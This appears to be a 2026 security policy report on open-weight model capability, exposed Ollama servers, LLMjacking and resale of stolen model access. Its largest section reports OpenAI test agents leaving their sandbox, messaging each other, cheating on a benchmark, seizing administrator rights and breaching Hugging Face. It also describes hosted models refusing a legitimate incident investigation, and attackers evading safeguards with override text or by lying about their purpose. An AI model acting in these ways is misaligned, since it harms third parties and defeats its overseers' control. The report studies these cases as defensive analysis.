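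A lag counted from the present day also grows until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after Epoch AI published its estimate. The lag for that model also depends on whether the count ends in October, when customers could first use it, or in November, when anyone could download it. The November date is more relevant to self-hosting, and the October date to attackers willing to use a hosted service.

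How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the tasks tested. The lag seems to be smallest in general ability, where *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average of four months since January 2026. On cyber tasks, open-weight models do better in short exercises than in long attacks. Lyptus Research found that the length of the cyber tasks the best models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and it estimated that open-weight models lag by the same amount of time. If both figures are right, the best open-weight models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

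Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, found that public tests underestimate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that the test questions, or similar ones, end up in training data. CAISI saw a similar pattern in software engineering. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote.

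The gap can also look larger than it is, because outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly. CAISI guarded against this by hosting GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Token limits also have a large effect on results. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of tasks GPT-5.3-Codex could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. A test with a low token limit may therefore measure how efficiently models use tokens as much as how capable they are.

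Together, the estimates suggest that open-weight models lag closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks, with the longer figure more likely for long attacks. AISI judged in December that the gap had broadly held since July. Closed models had also continued to improve, and by October the best scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. But a steady lag doesn't give defenders lasting safety, because the models that attackers can download keep getting more capable. Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier in June, and by November anyone with enough computing power could run a model that matched it on the new ranges.

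For many attackers, the practical lag is probably shorter than any of these figures. Both institutes switched off the closed models' provider-side safeguards to measure their maximum cyber capability, but a criminal with an ordinary account gets the models with those safeguards on. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's safeguards, but someone who cannot may get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger model that refuses the task.

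## The survey of 175,000 exposed model servers

An attacker who wants to run an open-weight model where no provider can monitor it needs a computer, and many owners have left their servers open to strangers. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a survey of these servers. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked on it with Censys, which scans the internet to map what is connected to it.

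Researchers looked for hosts (computers with their own internet address) running Ollama, a popular free program for self-hosting open-weight models. Over 293 days, their scanners recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries.

### Why the total exceeds any one day's count

The total includes every host that the scanners detected at any time in almost ten months, even if it was online for only an afternoon. A much smaller group of hosts accounted for most of the detections.

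| How often the scanners saw a host | Share of hosts | Approximate number | Share of sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | 63,000 | Under 1% |
| 2 to 100 times | 51% | 89,000 | About 23% |
| More than 100 times | 13% | 23,000 | Nearly 76% |

The 23,000 persistent hosts matter most for security, because a server that will soon be offline is of little use to an attacker. They also account for most of the activity, which SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* wrongly attributes to short-lived hosts.

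The survey averaged about 24,700 sightings a day. If the scanners recorded each host roughly once a day, about that many hosts were reachable on a typical day, or a seventh of the total. SentinelLABS does not say how often it scanned, but Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a similar number, 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025.

More than half of those were in a single Amazon network, and Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots, decoy systems set up to record what attackers send to them. Most hosts in that network appeared to run 49 or more different services at once, while no host at Hetzner, a German cloud company, ran more than 26. Removing the suspicious hosts left about 10,600. SentinelLABS does not mention removing honeypots, so its total may include many.

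A scanner can also mistake another program for a model server. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of devices at the edges of networks, points out that an open connection is not enough evidence. The scanner also needs a reply from the software and some sign of a model behind it.

A real, reachable server may not be useful at a given moment. Censys sent two harmless questions to the models on its 10,600 hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one, though some of the others may have been too slow. In April 2026, insecurestack checked 254 European hosts at different times of day and found a model running on 8–12% of them (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, 2026). The rest were reachable but idle.

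### How a private server becomes public

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting makes it accept requests from other machines. People often do this because they want to use the model from a second computer, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). For example, a developer might rent a cloud server with a powerful graphics card and change the setting to use the model from a laptop. If nothing else restricts access, anyone on the internet can then use it too.

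Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, describes a less obvious way that servers become exposed. Many people run Ollama in a container, a package that bundles a program with everything it needs. Ollama's own example of this setup makes the server reachable from outside, and the container software sends traffic around a common firewall tool, so an owner may believe the firewall is blocking strangers when it is not.

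Anyone who can reach the server can use it, because Ollama does not require a login. They can also delete models, download others onto the machine and create versions with new instructions. A stranger could change how a customer-service assistant behaves, and its owner might not notice.

Users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023. Ollama's maintainers rejected working code for one in September 2024. They argue that users need many different kinds of login and that Ollama should concentrate on running models. They advise users to put a proxy, a separate program that checks who is connecting, in front of the server. LeakIX calls this negligence and compares it with the case of MongoDB, a database program that also came without a login. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB's developer eventually changed the defaults.

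The maintainers' argument is reasonable for a company that already has a login system. It is a poor fit for hobbyists, who are unlikely to set up a proxy. It also does not explain why Ollama gives no warning when a user opens the server to other machines, since a warning would work with any kind of login.

### Who runs the hosts

SentinelLABS classified the hosts in two ways and got very different results. By type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet connections. When SentinelLABS grouped them into broader tiers, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32% and the largest cloud companies for another 32%. It could not classify between 16% and 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

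The 175,108 hosts do not each represent a separate organisation. Many probably belong to private individuals, and one company may run dozens. The total may also count some home computers more than once, because internet providers often change their customers' IP addresses. SentinelLABS does not say whether it corrected for this.

LeakIX, by contrast, counted 12,269 servers in February 2026 and described them as cloud deployments rather than hobbyist setups on home networks. That description is too sweeping, because the four cloud companies it names account for only about 4,100 of the servers, a third of the total. The two studies can still be reconciled. SentinelLABS found that servers rented from smaller cloud companies tended to stay online, while home machines stored more models but ran them less often. A count over ten months will pick up many home machines that a one-day count misses.

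The type of network also affects who can shut down an exposed server. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but no one has comparable authority over a computer in someone's home. Even in the cloud, insecurestack points out, an outsider cannot tell a student's project from a system that processes a bank's customer data.

### Advertised tools and connected tools

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model work as an agent. SentinelLABS describes these hosts as configured to run code and interact with other systems. SecurityWeek went slightly further, writing that roughly half of the hosts "could execute code". If that were right, about 84,000 owners would have given strangers a way to act on their systems.

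Ollama's documentation supports a much weaker conclusion. *Show model details* lists what a server returns when someone asks about one of its models, including the model's licence, size and capabilities, which the documentation defines as a "list of supported features". An entry for tools means that the model can write a tool request in the right format. It doesn't show whether the owner has connected any tools.

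The tools belong to whoever sends the request. Ollama's *Tool calling* explains that the program contacting the server supplies the list of tools and runs whichever one the model selects. The documentation for Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, says that the model never gets access to the tools themselves.

In the laptop example, a stranger who contacts the model server directly might get the model to write a request for an inventory lookup. But the server would return that request to the stranger, whose software has no connection to the inventory.

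The 48% is therefore best read as the share of hosts with at least one model that supports tool calling. An attacker can still use such a model by connecting it to an agent framework and their own tools. They would then be using the owner's hardware to run the model for attacks on other people, but this would not give them control of the owner's files or accounts.

Strangers can reach connected tools when an owner exposes the agent framework as well. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that Censys found more than 54,000 exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their personal accounts. Censys also found nearly 114,000 systems running n8n, which links AI agents to other applications. These numbers are more relevant to the danger SentinelLABS describes, though Censys did not establish how many of the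 systems an attacker could exploit.

### The 201 hosts with guardrails removed

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its guardrails. These instructions go in the system prompt, the text given to the model before each conversation.

The true number must be higher. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could see the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models. If the hidden prompts were similar, the number would be nearer 800, or about 0.5% of hosts. That estimate is rough, partly because a host can have several models. The researchers also counted only standardised wording, so they would have missed owners who wrote their own. A model with the refusals removed from its weights, like those the operator in the Acronis case used, does not need such a prompt.

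Reuters also reports that 7.5% of the visible system prompts could enable harmful activity, a larger figure that covers a much wider range of content, including scams, hate speech and theft of personal data. Neither Reuters nor SentinelLABS explains how the researchers decided which prompts to include, so the 7.5% is harder to interpret than the 201.

Novelists and security testers also run into refusals, so an owner who removes a model's guardrails is not necessarily a criminal. Some owners may not know the guardrails were removed, because a visitor to an exposed server can create a model with new instructions.

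The count also has little bearing on what strangers can do with the other hosts, because strangers can send their own instructions with each request.

### Which risks the researchers observed

SentinelLABS names four main risks. In each case the scans revealed the conditions for harm, and the researchers inferred the harm itself.

| Risk | What the scans showed | What SentinelLABS inferred |
|---|---|---|
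| Stolen computing power | About 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time on average | Attackers can run large jobs on them at the owners' expense |
| Access to internal data | Chat models next to models used for searching documents | Some servers give strangers a path to private documents |
| Disguised traffic | Many hosts on home and telecom networks | Attackers can make their traffic look like an ordinary household's |
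| Dependence on a few models | The same three model families leading by every measure | One flaw could affect a large share of hosts at once |

The case for stolen computing power is the strongest because an attacker needs only an open server, and a honeypot has since recorded attackers looking for such servers. But most of the models are small. In the Censys snapshot, about 87% of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes, far less than the open-weight models that governments test for hacking ability. Models this small are good enough for the uses SentinelLABS expects, such as spam, deceptive emails and disinformation, but would probably perform poorly in a long intrusion. However, insecurestack found some models in the European sample in formats that need expensive data-centre hardware.

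The claim that exposed servers put internal data at risk has the same weakness as the tool-calling figure. Companies often pair a chat model with an embedding model, which turns passages of text into numbers so that software can find the relevant ones. But the documents normally sit in a separate application, which looks up passages and adds them to the request. A stranger who can reach only the model server cannot search those documents. In SentinelLABS's example, an attacker asks for a summary of a company's plans, which works only if the application is exposed too.

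ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes a flaw in the Ollama server software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory without logging in. The security company Cyera found the flaw.

Disguised traffic is the least well supported of the four. Websites tend to trust home addresses more than data-centre addresses, but a model server returns text to whoever sends it a request and does not browse the web for them. SentinelLABS's scenario requires connected tools, which its scans could not detect. An attacker who took over the whole machine through a software flaw could route traffic through it, and LeakIX estimated that roughly 1,000 of its 12,269 servers ran versions with such a flaw.

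The survey provides good evidence of dependence on a few models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the top three by number of hosts, sightings and days online. About 48% of hosts also used the same format for compressing models to fit on ordinary hardware. But SentinelLABS gives no example of a flaw in a model or format that would affect every host using it. The shared server software is a more immediate concern, since the flaws that Cyera and LeakIX describe were both in Ollama. The survey covered only Ollama servers, so it cannot show how much self-hosting in general depends on that software.

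### Later counts

Researchers have counted exposed Ollama servers several times since, and their results range from under 8,000 to over 300,000.

| Date | Who counted | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Censys | 21,100 in one day, or about 10,600 without suspected honeypots |
| January 2026 | SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,108 over 293 days |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | 12,269 |
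| April 2026 | insecurestack | More than 25,000 |
| May 2026 | Cyera, according to ThaiCERT | More than 300,000 |
| November 2026 | Rapid7, according to Cornelißen | 7,675 |

These numbers do not form a trend, because each team searched differently. The one search that was run twice showed a 22-fold increase, but the real growth was likely far smaller. Cisco Talos found 1,139 servers with that search in September 2025, and insecurestack repeated it in April. Although insecurestack argues that better indexing cannot explain the increase, Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month as Talos's count, so the index Talos used was probably missing most of them.

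The evidence of growth is better for AI software as a whole. Sabin reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running any of 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up 63% from about 164,000 in October 2025.

In its scan of 10 November, the security company Rapid7 also found traces of outsiders in the lists of installed models on 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers (54.8%). These included models loaded from unfamiliar addresses. Some traces dated from June, so the owners had apparently not noticed them for five months. A trace shows that a stranger could change something on the server, but it usually doesn't show what the stranger wanted. Cornelißen does not say whether Rapid7 excluded honeypots, which would attract such visitors too.

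Rapid7's scan also points to a risk to owners that SentinelLABS did not consider. Of the open servers, 79% listed at least one model that runs on Ollama's cloud service instead of the owner's machine. If the owner has left the server signed in, a stranger could use these models through the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it does not know how many servers were signed in.

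## The honeypot that captured an agent built to hijack other people's models

In the summer of 2026, a group of attackers sent the full instructions for an AI agent to a honeypot that the security company Symantec had set up to pose as an unprotected AI service. The attackers expected a working model to carry them out. The instructions showed Symantec what this group wanted, which can't be learned from scans that count the model servers strangers can reach.

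Symantec published its findings on 21 October. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Its instructions were to look for targets, break into common web software, steal databases and login details, and secretly install cryptocurrency miners, programs that use a computer's processor to earn digital money. The agent was also built for LLMjacking, so it would plan its actions using someone else's model.

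### The operators' tools and the victim's model

The operators supplied the goal, the instructions and the tools. The hijacked model would decide what to do next, and its owner would pay for the computing. The tools would then attack other organisations, which might have no connection to the model's owner. According to Markovic, Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar stressed that the stolen model "plans and drives the attack".

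An agent's tools run on the requester's side, so an exposed server can be useful in an attack even if it has no tools of its own.

The captured request contained about 74 tool definitions, although a summary in its instructions named only a handful. Some of the tools were for controlling a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker has already taken over. Symantec could read what the tools were supposed to do but could not tell from the definitions alone whether the tools worked.

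The limit of 100,000 steps is too high to restrict the agent much. If each step took ten seconds, the agent would need more than 11 days to reach it. At one cent per step, a full run would cost the model's owner $1,000, a fifth of the estimated model bill for the Cairn campaign.

A day later, the honeypot received another request from a different address, containing a disguised script to install cryptocurrency-mining software, hide it and erase logs. The script seems to have been written for servers that manage cameras. Such servers would be poorly suited to running a large language model, but they can still mine cryptocurrency, so attackers can profit from computers that have no model worth stealing.

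### The systems the operators wanted

The operators were looking for several kinds of system. Most AI tools accept requests in the same format, so one scanner can find all of them.

| System | What the attacker gains | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted model servers left open | A model that no provider is monitoring | Processing time, and rent if the server is in the cloud |
| Gateways, which pass a company's requests to its paid AI accounts | Hosted models, possibly the strongest available | Fees for every token |
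| Internal test systems that someone set up in a hurry | Whatever model the team was testing | Processing time or fees, depending on the model |
| Servers that connect models to tools | Possible access to the tools and the data behind them | Processing time, and possibly stolen data |

The gateways are probably the most valuable to an agent like this one, because they can lead to a frontier model, whereas most exposed servers run small ones. The operators' instructions included text meant to override commercial models' safety controls, so they seem to have expected to reach some of those models.

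Attackers also move quickly when someone discloses a flaw in gateway software. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, which the security company recorded on a worldwide network of honeypots. Some tried to exploit a critical flaw in a popular gateway program within five days of its disclosure.

Servers that connect models to tools carry a different danger from plain model servers. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Depending on what the owner has connected, a stranger who reaches an MCP server may be able to read source code, copy customer records or run commands on the company's machines.

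Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that searches for MCP servers made up 60% of all attack traffic in one investigation by the end of January 2026. The searches came from a different attacker than the one selling access to stolen models, and they seemed to be preparation for moving further into companies' networks.

### Why a hijacked model protects the attacker

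An AI provider can investigate and ban an attacker who opens an account, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage case. A hijacked self-hosted server has no provider to do this. If the attacker uses a gateway or a stolen access key, the provider sees requests from a real company with a normal payment history. A ban would cut off that company, and the attacker could move to another victim's account. Spreading the requests over many victims would also make them harder to recognise as one campaign.

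A model provider's filters can still block harmful requests sent from a stolen account. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a stronger hosted model with more guardrails and a weaker self-hosted one with fewer.

Hijacking a model also gives the operators only limited anonymity. It hides them from the model's provider, but it does not hide their tools' traffic from the organisations they attack. The operators also have to send the stolen model their instructions, their list of tools and the results so far, so an owner who records requests can read the whole plan, which is how Symantec got it. But few owners seem to check, judging by the old traces of outsiders that Rapid7 found on open servers.

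### What the capture shows about real attacks

Symantec's honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses before the report came out. Most callers were looking for model servers, trying stolen access keys or checking for exposed configuration files. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, each address sent an average of about six requests or fewer, which looks much more like scanning than using the honeypot for long attacks.

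The number of addresses is a poor guide to the number of attackers, since one attacker can use many addresses. Some callers may not be attackers, because research teams also scan the internet for exposed servers and honest users can reach a honeypot by mistake. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* (31 August 2026) describes how someone found a decoy model and offered it to others as part of a "free" AI service. A genuine coding agent then sent the decoy its session history, file contents and a list of its tools.

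The captured instructions are much better evidence than the number of requests, because they leave little doubt about what the operators intended and show how the agent was supposed to work. They don't show a successful attack, since the honeypot did not run any of the tools. It is also unknown how many real servers received the same instructions, whether their models followed them, and how far any attack got. The agent in Zhuhai also ran without approval but didn't break into anything.

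Other honeypots have recorded similar attempts. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent hijacking exposed AI backends to power offensive operations* describes an outsider who connected to an exposed model server on 19 March 2026 and sent it definitions for 150 security-testing tools. On 12 June, Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed another attacker using an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool.

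These cases make it unlikely that Symantec found an isolated case. They also show that the shift Symantec describes, from trying to trick public chatbots to building AI into attack tools, had begun months earlier. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had already built Claude into an attack framework, though they accessed it through a commercial service.

Zenity goes further than Symantec and says that attackers are using hijacked models to run agents against live targets. If so, some of these attacks have gone beyond preparation, though they may not have succeeded.

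Symantec's researchers say that none of the techniques were new, but that combining them in one agent lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign. That is plausible for someone who receives the finished agent, but building it still takes skill. A weak stolen model could also be as unreliable as the self-hosted models in the Acronis case.

### How criminals resell stolen access

Honeypots contain nothing of value, so they can't show how LLMjacking harms real victims. The best evidence of this harm comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant had investigated several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

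According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), these intruders most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential, such as a key that lets one program log in to another, rather than through an open model server. They then searched for more credentials and gave themselves further access.

A company can become a victim even if it doesn't use AI. In several of the incidents, the victim had never turned on the cloud provider's AI services. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) explains that the thieves turned them on with stolen keys and ran up charges within minutes or hours. Such a company is unlikely to be monitoring its AI spending, because it doesn't expect any.

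Google also found that criminals had begun to specialise. Some break in and steal access, and others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers". These paid services combine many stolen accounts and send customers' requests through them. The customers don't have to steal anything or know whose account they are using.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and shifted almost $1 million in costs to a single victim. Google does not seem to have published the number of subscribers, but suppose each used $2,000 worth of computing a month. Then 500 monthly subscriptions would cost the victim $1 million and earn the reseller only $30,000. The service could make money at that price only because the victim paid for the models.

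The security company Sophos (2026) independently found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. This supports Google's account of a market but gives little indication of its size.

### The bills

The worst-hit victims in Mandiant's cases incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and some reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. In one incident, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 per second. A monthly invoice would arrive too late to stop that, so a victim needs a spending limit or an immediate alert.

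The losses have grown since Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking and published the first documented cases in mid-2024. The company's worst-case estimate then was $46,000 a day, and the highest losses in Google's report are more than twice that.

Mandiant's clients are not typical victims, however, because a company is more likely to call in outside investigators after losing $500,000 than after losing $500. Google also sells cloud security. Its report gives no average loss to show how common large bills are, so the figures are best read as evidence of how bad a case can get.

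Companies that own their hardware face smaller bills when an attacker hijacks a model, but they may take longer to notice. The machine's processor limits how much text the attacker can generate, and the main effects on the owner are higher electricity use and slower service. A stolen cloud account can give the attacker far more capacity, but it also produces charges that someone may question.

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking usually drains a victim's resources slowly, whereas stolen model access can be sold at once. The agent in Symantec's honeypot was designed to do both, which makes sense because a hijacked computer without a useful model can still mine cryptocurrency.

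### What free models change for attackers

Stolen access to models makes attacks cheaper. In the Cairn campaign, free models would have reduced the estimated cost per breached company, including labour, from $110 to $60, though the campaign was already cheap.

The effect on the choice of model could matter more. Attackers who pay their own bills have a good reason to use a cheap model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers using someone else's account can ignore the price and use the strongest model whose safeguards they can get past.

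John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, therefore argues that securing these accounts also protects others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". The evidence for such a deluge is still limited, because Google's figures measure stolen use, not what the buyers did with it. Some buyers may just want a cheap coding assistant. David has seen many Reddit posts offering "unlimited premium AI" for about $20 a month. A reader could easily mistake such an offer for an ordinary discount, and the price alone doesn't prove that the seller uses stolen keys.

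Such buyers take a risk too. The coding session that reached the decoy in the SANS ISC case contained private files and working notes, and a criminal running a similar service could have read them or altered the model's answers.

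## The Hugging Face breach and the defenders' self-hosted model

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for open-weight models. The agents ran on closed models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and no criminal directed them. They attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find the answers to the test there.

When hosted models refused to help, Hugging Face's investigators used a copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Supporters of open weights began citing the incident within days, before OpenAI had acknowledged its role.

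### How a test became an intrusion

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known weakness in real software into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model never intended for release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block customers' high-risk requests. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

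The first warning signs came in late May, weeks before the breach, when an OpenAI team noticed that agents in training were reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

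By 8 July the agents were online again and sharing their discoveries. They searched other companies' services for solutions. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, collected login details and copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI discovered its own role partly by chance. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security team to agents that had gained administrator rights inside the company's research systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login details found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them,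 and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

OpenAI first acknowledged this publicly on 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That is true, but the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The agents gained nothing from the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer to their task by cheating, but they kept looking for a proper solution because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning, but the agents went ahead.

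The evidence for this account is unusually good. In the 2025 espionage case, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's records. Here, Hugging Face published its findings before it knew who the attacker was, and OpenAI later supplied logs of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, also investigated the models' behaviour. The missed warnings are harder to check, because only OpenAI has the records of what its staff knew.

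Like OpenAI, AISI lost control of agents during testing that month. Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point* describes an AISI test in which agents with lowered safeguards took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Such tests depend on the sandbox and on people willing to stop a test when an alert comes in.

### The evidence that hosted models refused

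Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts when a pattern among them revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, which would have taken one person about seven working weeks at one minute per event. Fortune (2026) gives a later count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but investigators could not tell which ones mattered without examining them.

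The team first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack material. Hugging Face complained that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the providers, but Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, guesses that they were Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse an attack by OpenAI's own models.

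The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. Analysis agents running on the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the login details involved and separated real damage from misleading traces. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

That estimate compares AI-assisted analysis with manual work, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 was better than a hosted model would have been. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that nobody has published a test of both kinds of model on the same evidence. Government testers had placed GLM-5.2 several months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, but for this investigation it was more useful than a stronger model that would not process the evidence.

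Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach for security managers, explains on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents had left test code all over Hugging Face's systems. Even after the analysis, the responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, which are malware that hides an intruder's presence. They rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies.

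Self-hosting also kept the evidence in-house. The log referred to stolen login details, which a hosted model's provider would have received with the rest of the log. A company can change its passwords, but evidence from a break-in may also include customers' medical or financial records, which it cannot change once another company has a copy.

Providers have a reason to block such material. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It had just made them stricter. In June the US government had imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases,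 and the government lifted the controls. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming.

Hugging Face may not have tried an Anthropic model, but other providers face the same choice, because a filter that checks only the material cannot distinguish an investigator's copy of attack code from a criminal's.

### What the breach adds to the case for open weights

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. He told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

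The breach is good evidence for part of Delangue's argument. His team had an urgent, legitimate task, and an open-weight model helped with it when several hosted models would not. But the company also had the hardware and skilled staff to run a large model at short notice. A small hospital in the same position might have had neither. Running a model can be harder than downloading it. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3.

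The breach does not support Delangue's description of the attackers. He spoke the day before OpenAI's announcement and assumed that people had started the attack and would have taken over later. His business also depends on open models, so he has an interest in the conclusion. However, criminals did use models with few or no refusals in other attacks in 2026.

Sacks's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Investigators' need to examine attack code is a reason to give them better access, but not a reason for providers to answer the same requests from everyone. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The administration Sacks had served had the opposite concern a month earlier, when it restricted Fable 5 because its guardrails seemed too weak.

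### Why a release cannot be undone

Opponents of open-weight release argue that attackers get the same model as defenders and can keep it forever. OpenAI's response to the breach is the best support the incident gives to their case. OpenAI had the only copy of the research model, and it deactivated that copy, encrypted it and restricted access to it. If the weights had been public, anyone with enough computing power could have continued to run the agents.

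However, keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. Although nobody had stolen or published the model, it attacked other companies from inside OpenAI's own test environment. Because OpenAI controlled the weights, it could stop the model, but only once someone had noticed what it was doing.

The incident also cannot show how much harm open-weight models do in criminals' hands, because the attack did not involve any. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If they do, an attacker could deliberately run agents like these on a self-hosted model, and no developer could shut them down.

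### Whether ordinary hacking needs a frontier model

Three weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, on the legal and security policy site Lawfare, that withholding the strongest models protects fewer people if attackers can manage without them. Uren thinks open-weight models are now good enough for routine break-ins, and that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on improving security.

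Uren's main example is a hacker in Ethiopia who used the hosted models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker was not especially skilled and often gave the models only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten policy violations, and the hacker got past these flags by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Uren believes that Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that can run locally, would now do just as well.

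Uren reports no test of Qwen on the same targets, so that comparison is a judgement. Other cases partly support it. The operator that Acronis studied breached several organisations with self-hosted models, but the agent in Zhuhai did not break into anything.

The Hugging Face breach provides little evidence about whether weaker models can carry out ordinary hacking, such as breaking into a poorly protected online shop. OpenAI describes its research model as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents found and used previously unknown weaknesses.

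The breach does give good support to another of Uren's claims, that a provider cannot tell legitimate security work from crime from the request alone. The hacker in Ethiopia got help after lying about his purpose, while Hugging Face got refusals when it sent real evidence for a legitimate reason. These cases show that a dishonest attacker can have an easier time than an honest investigator. They cannot be used to calculate how often guardrails make each kind of mistake, because they involved different requests and probably different models.

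His prediction that everyone will have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer has only partly come true. Anyone can now download a model that matched Mythos 5 in government tests, but the largest open-weight models still need far more hardware than most people own.

### Who a withheld model delays

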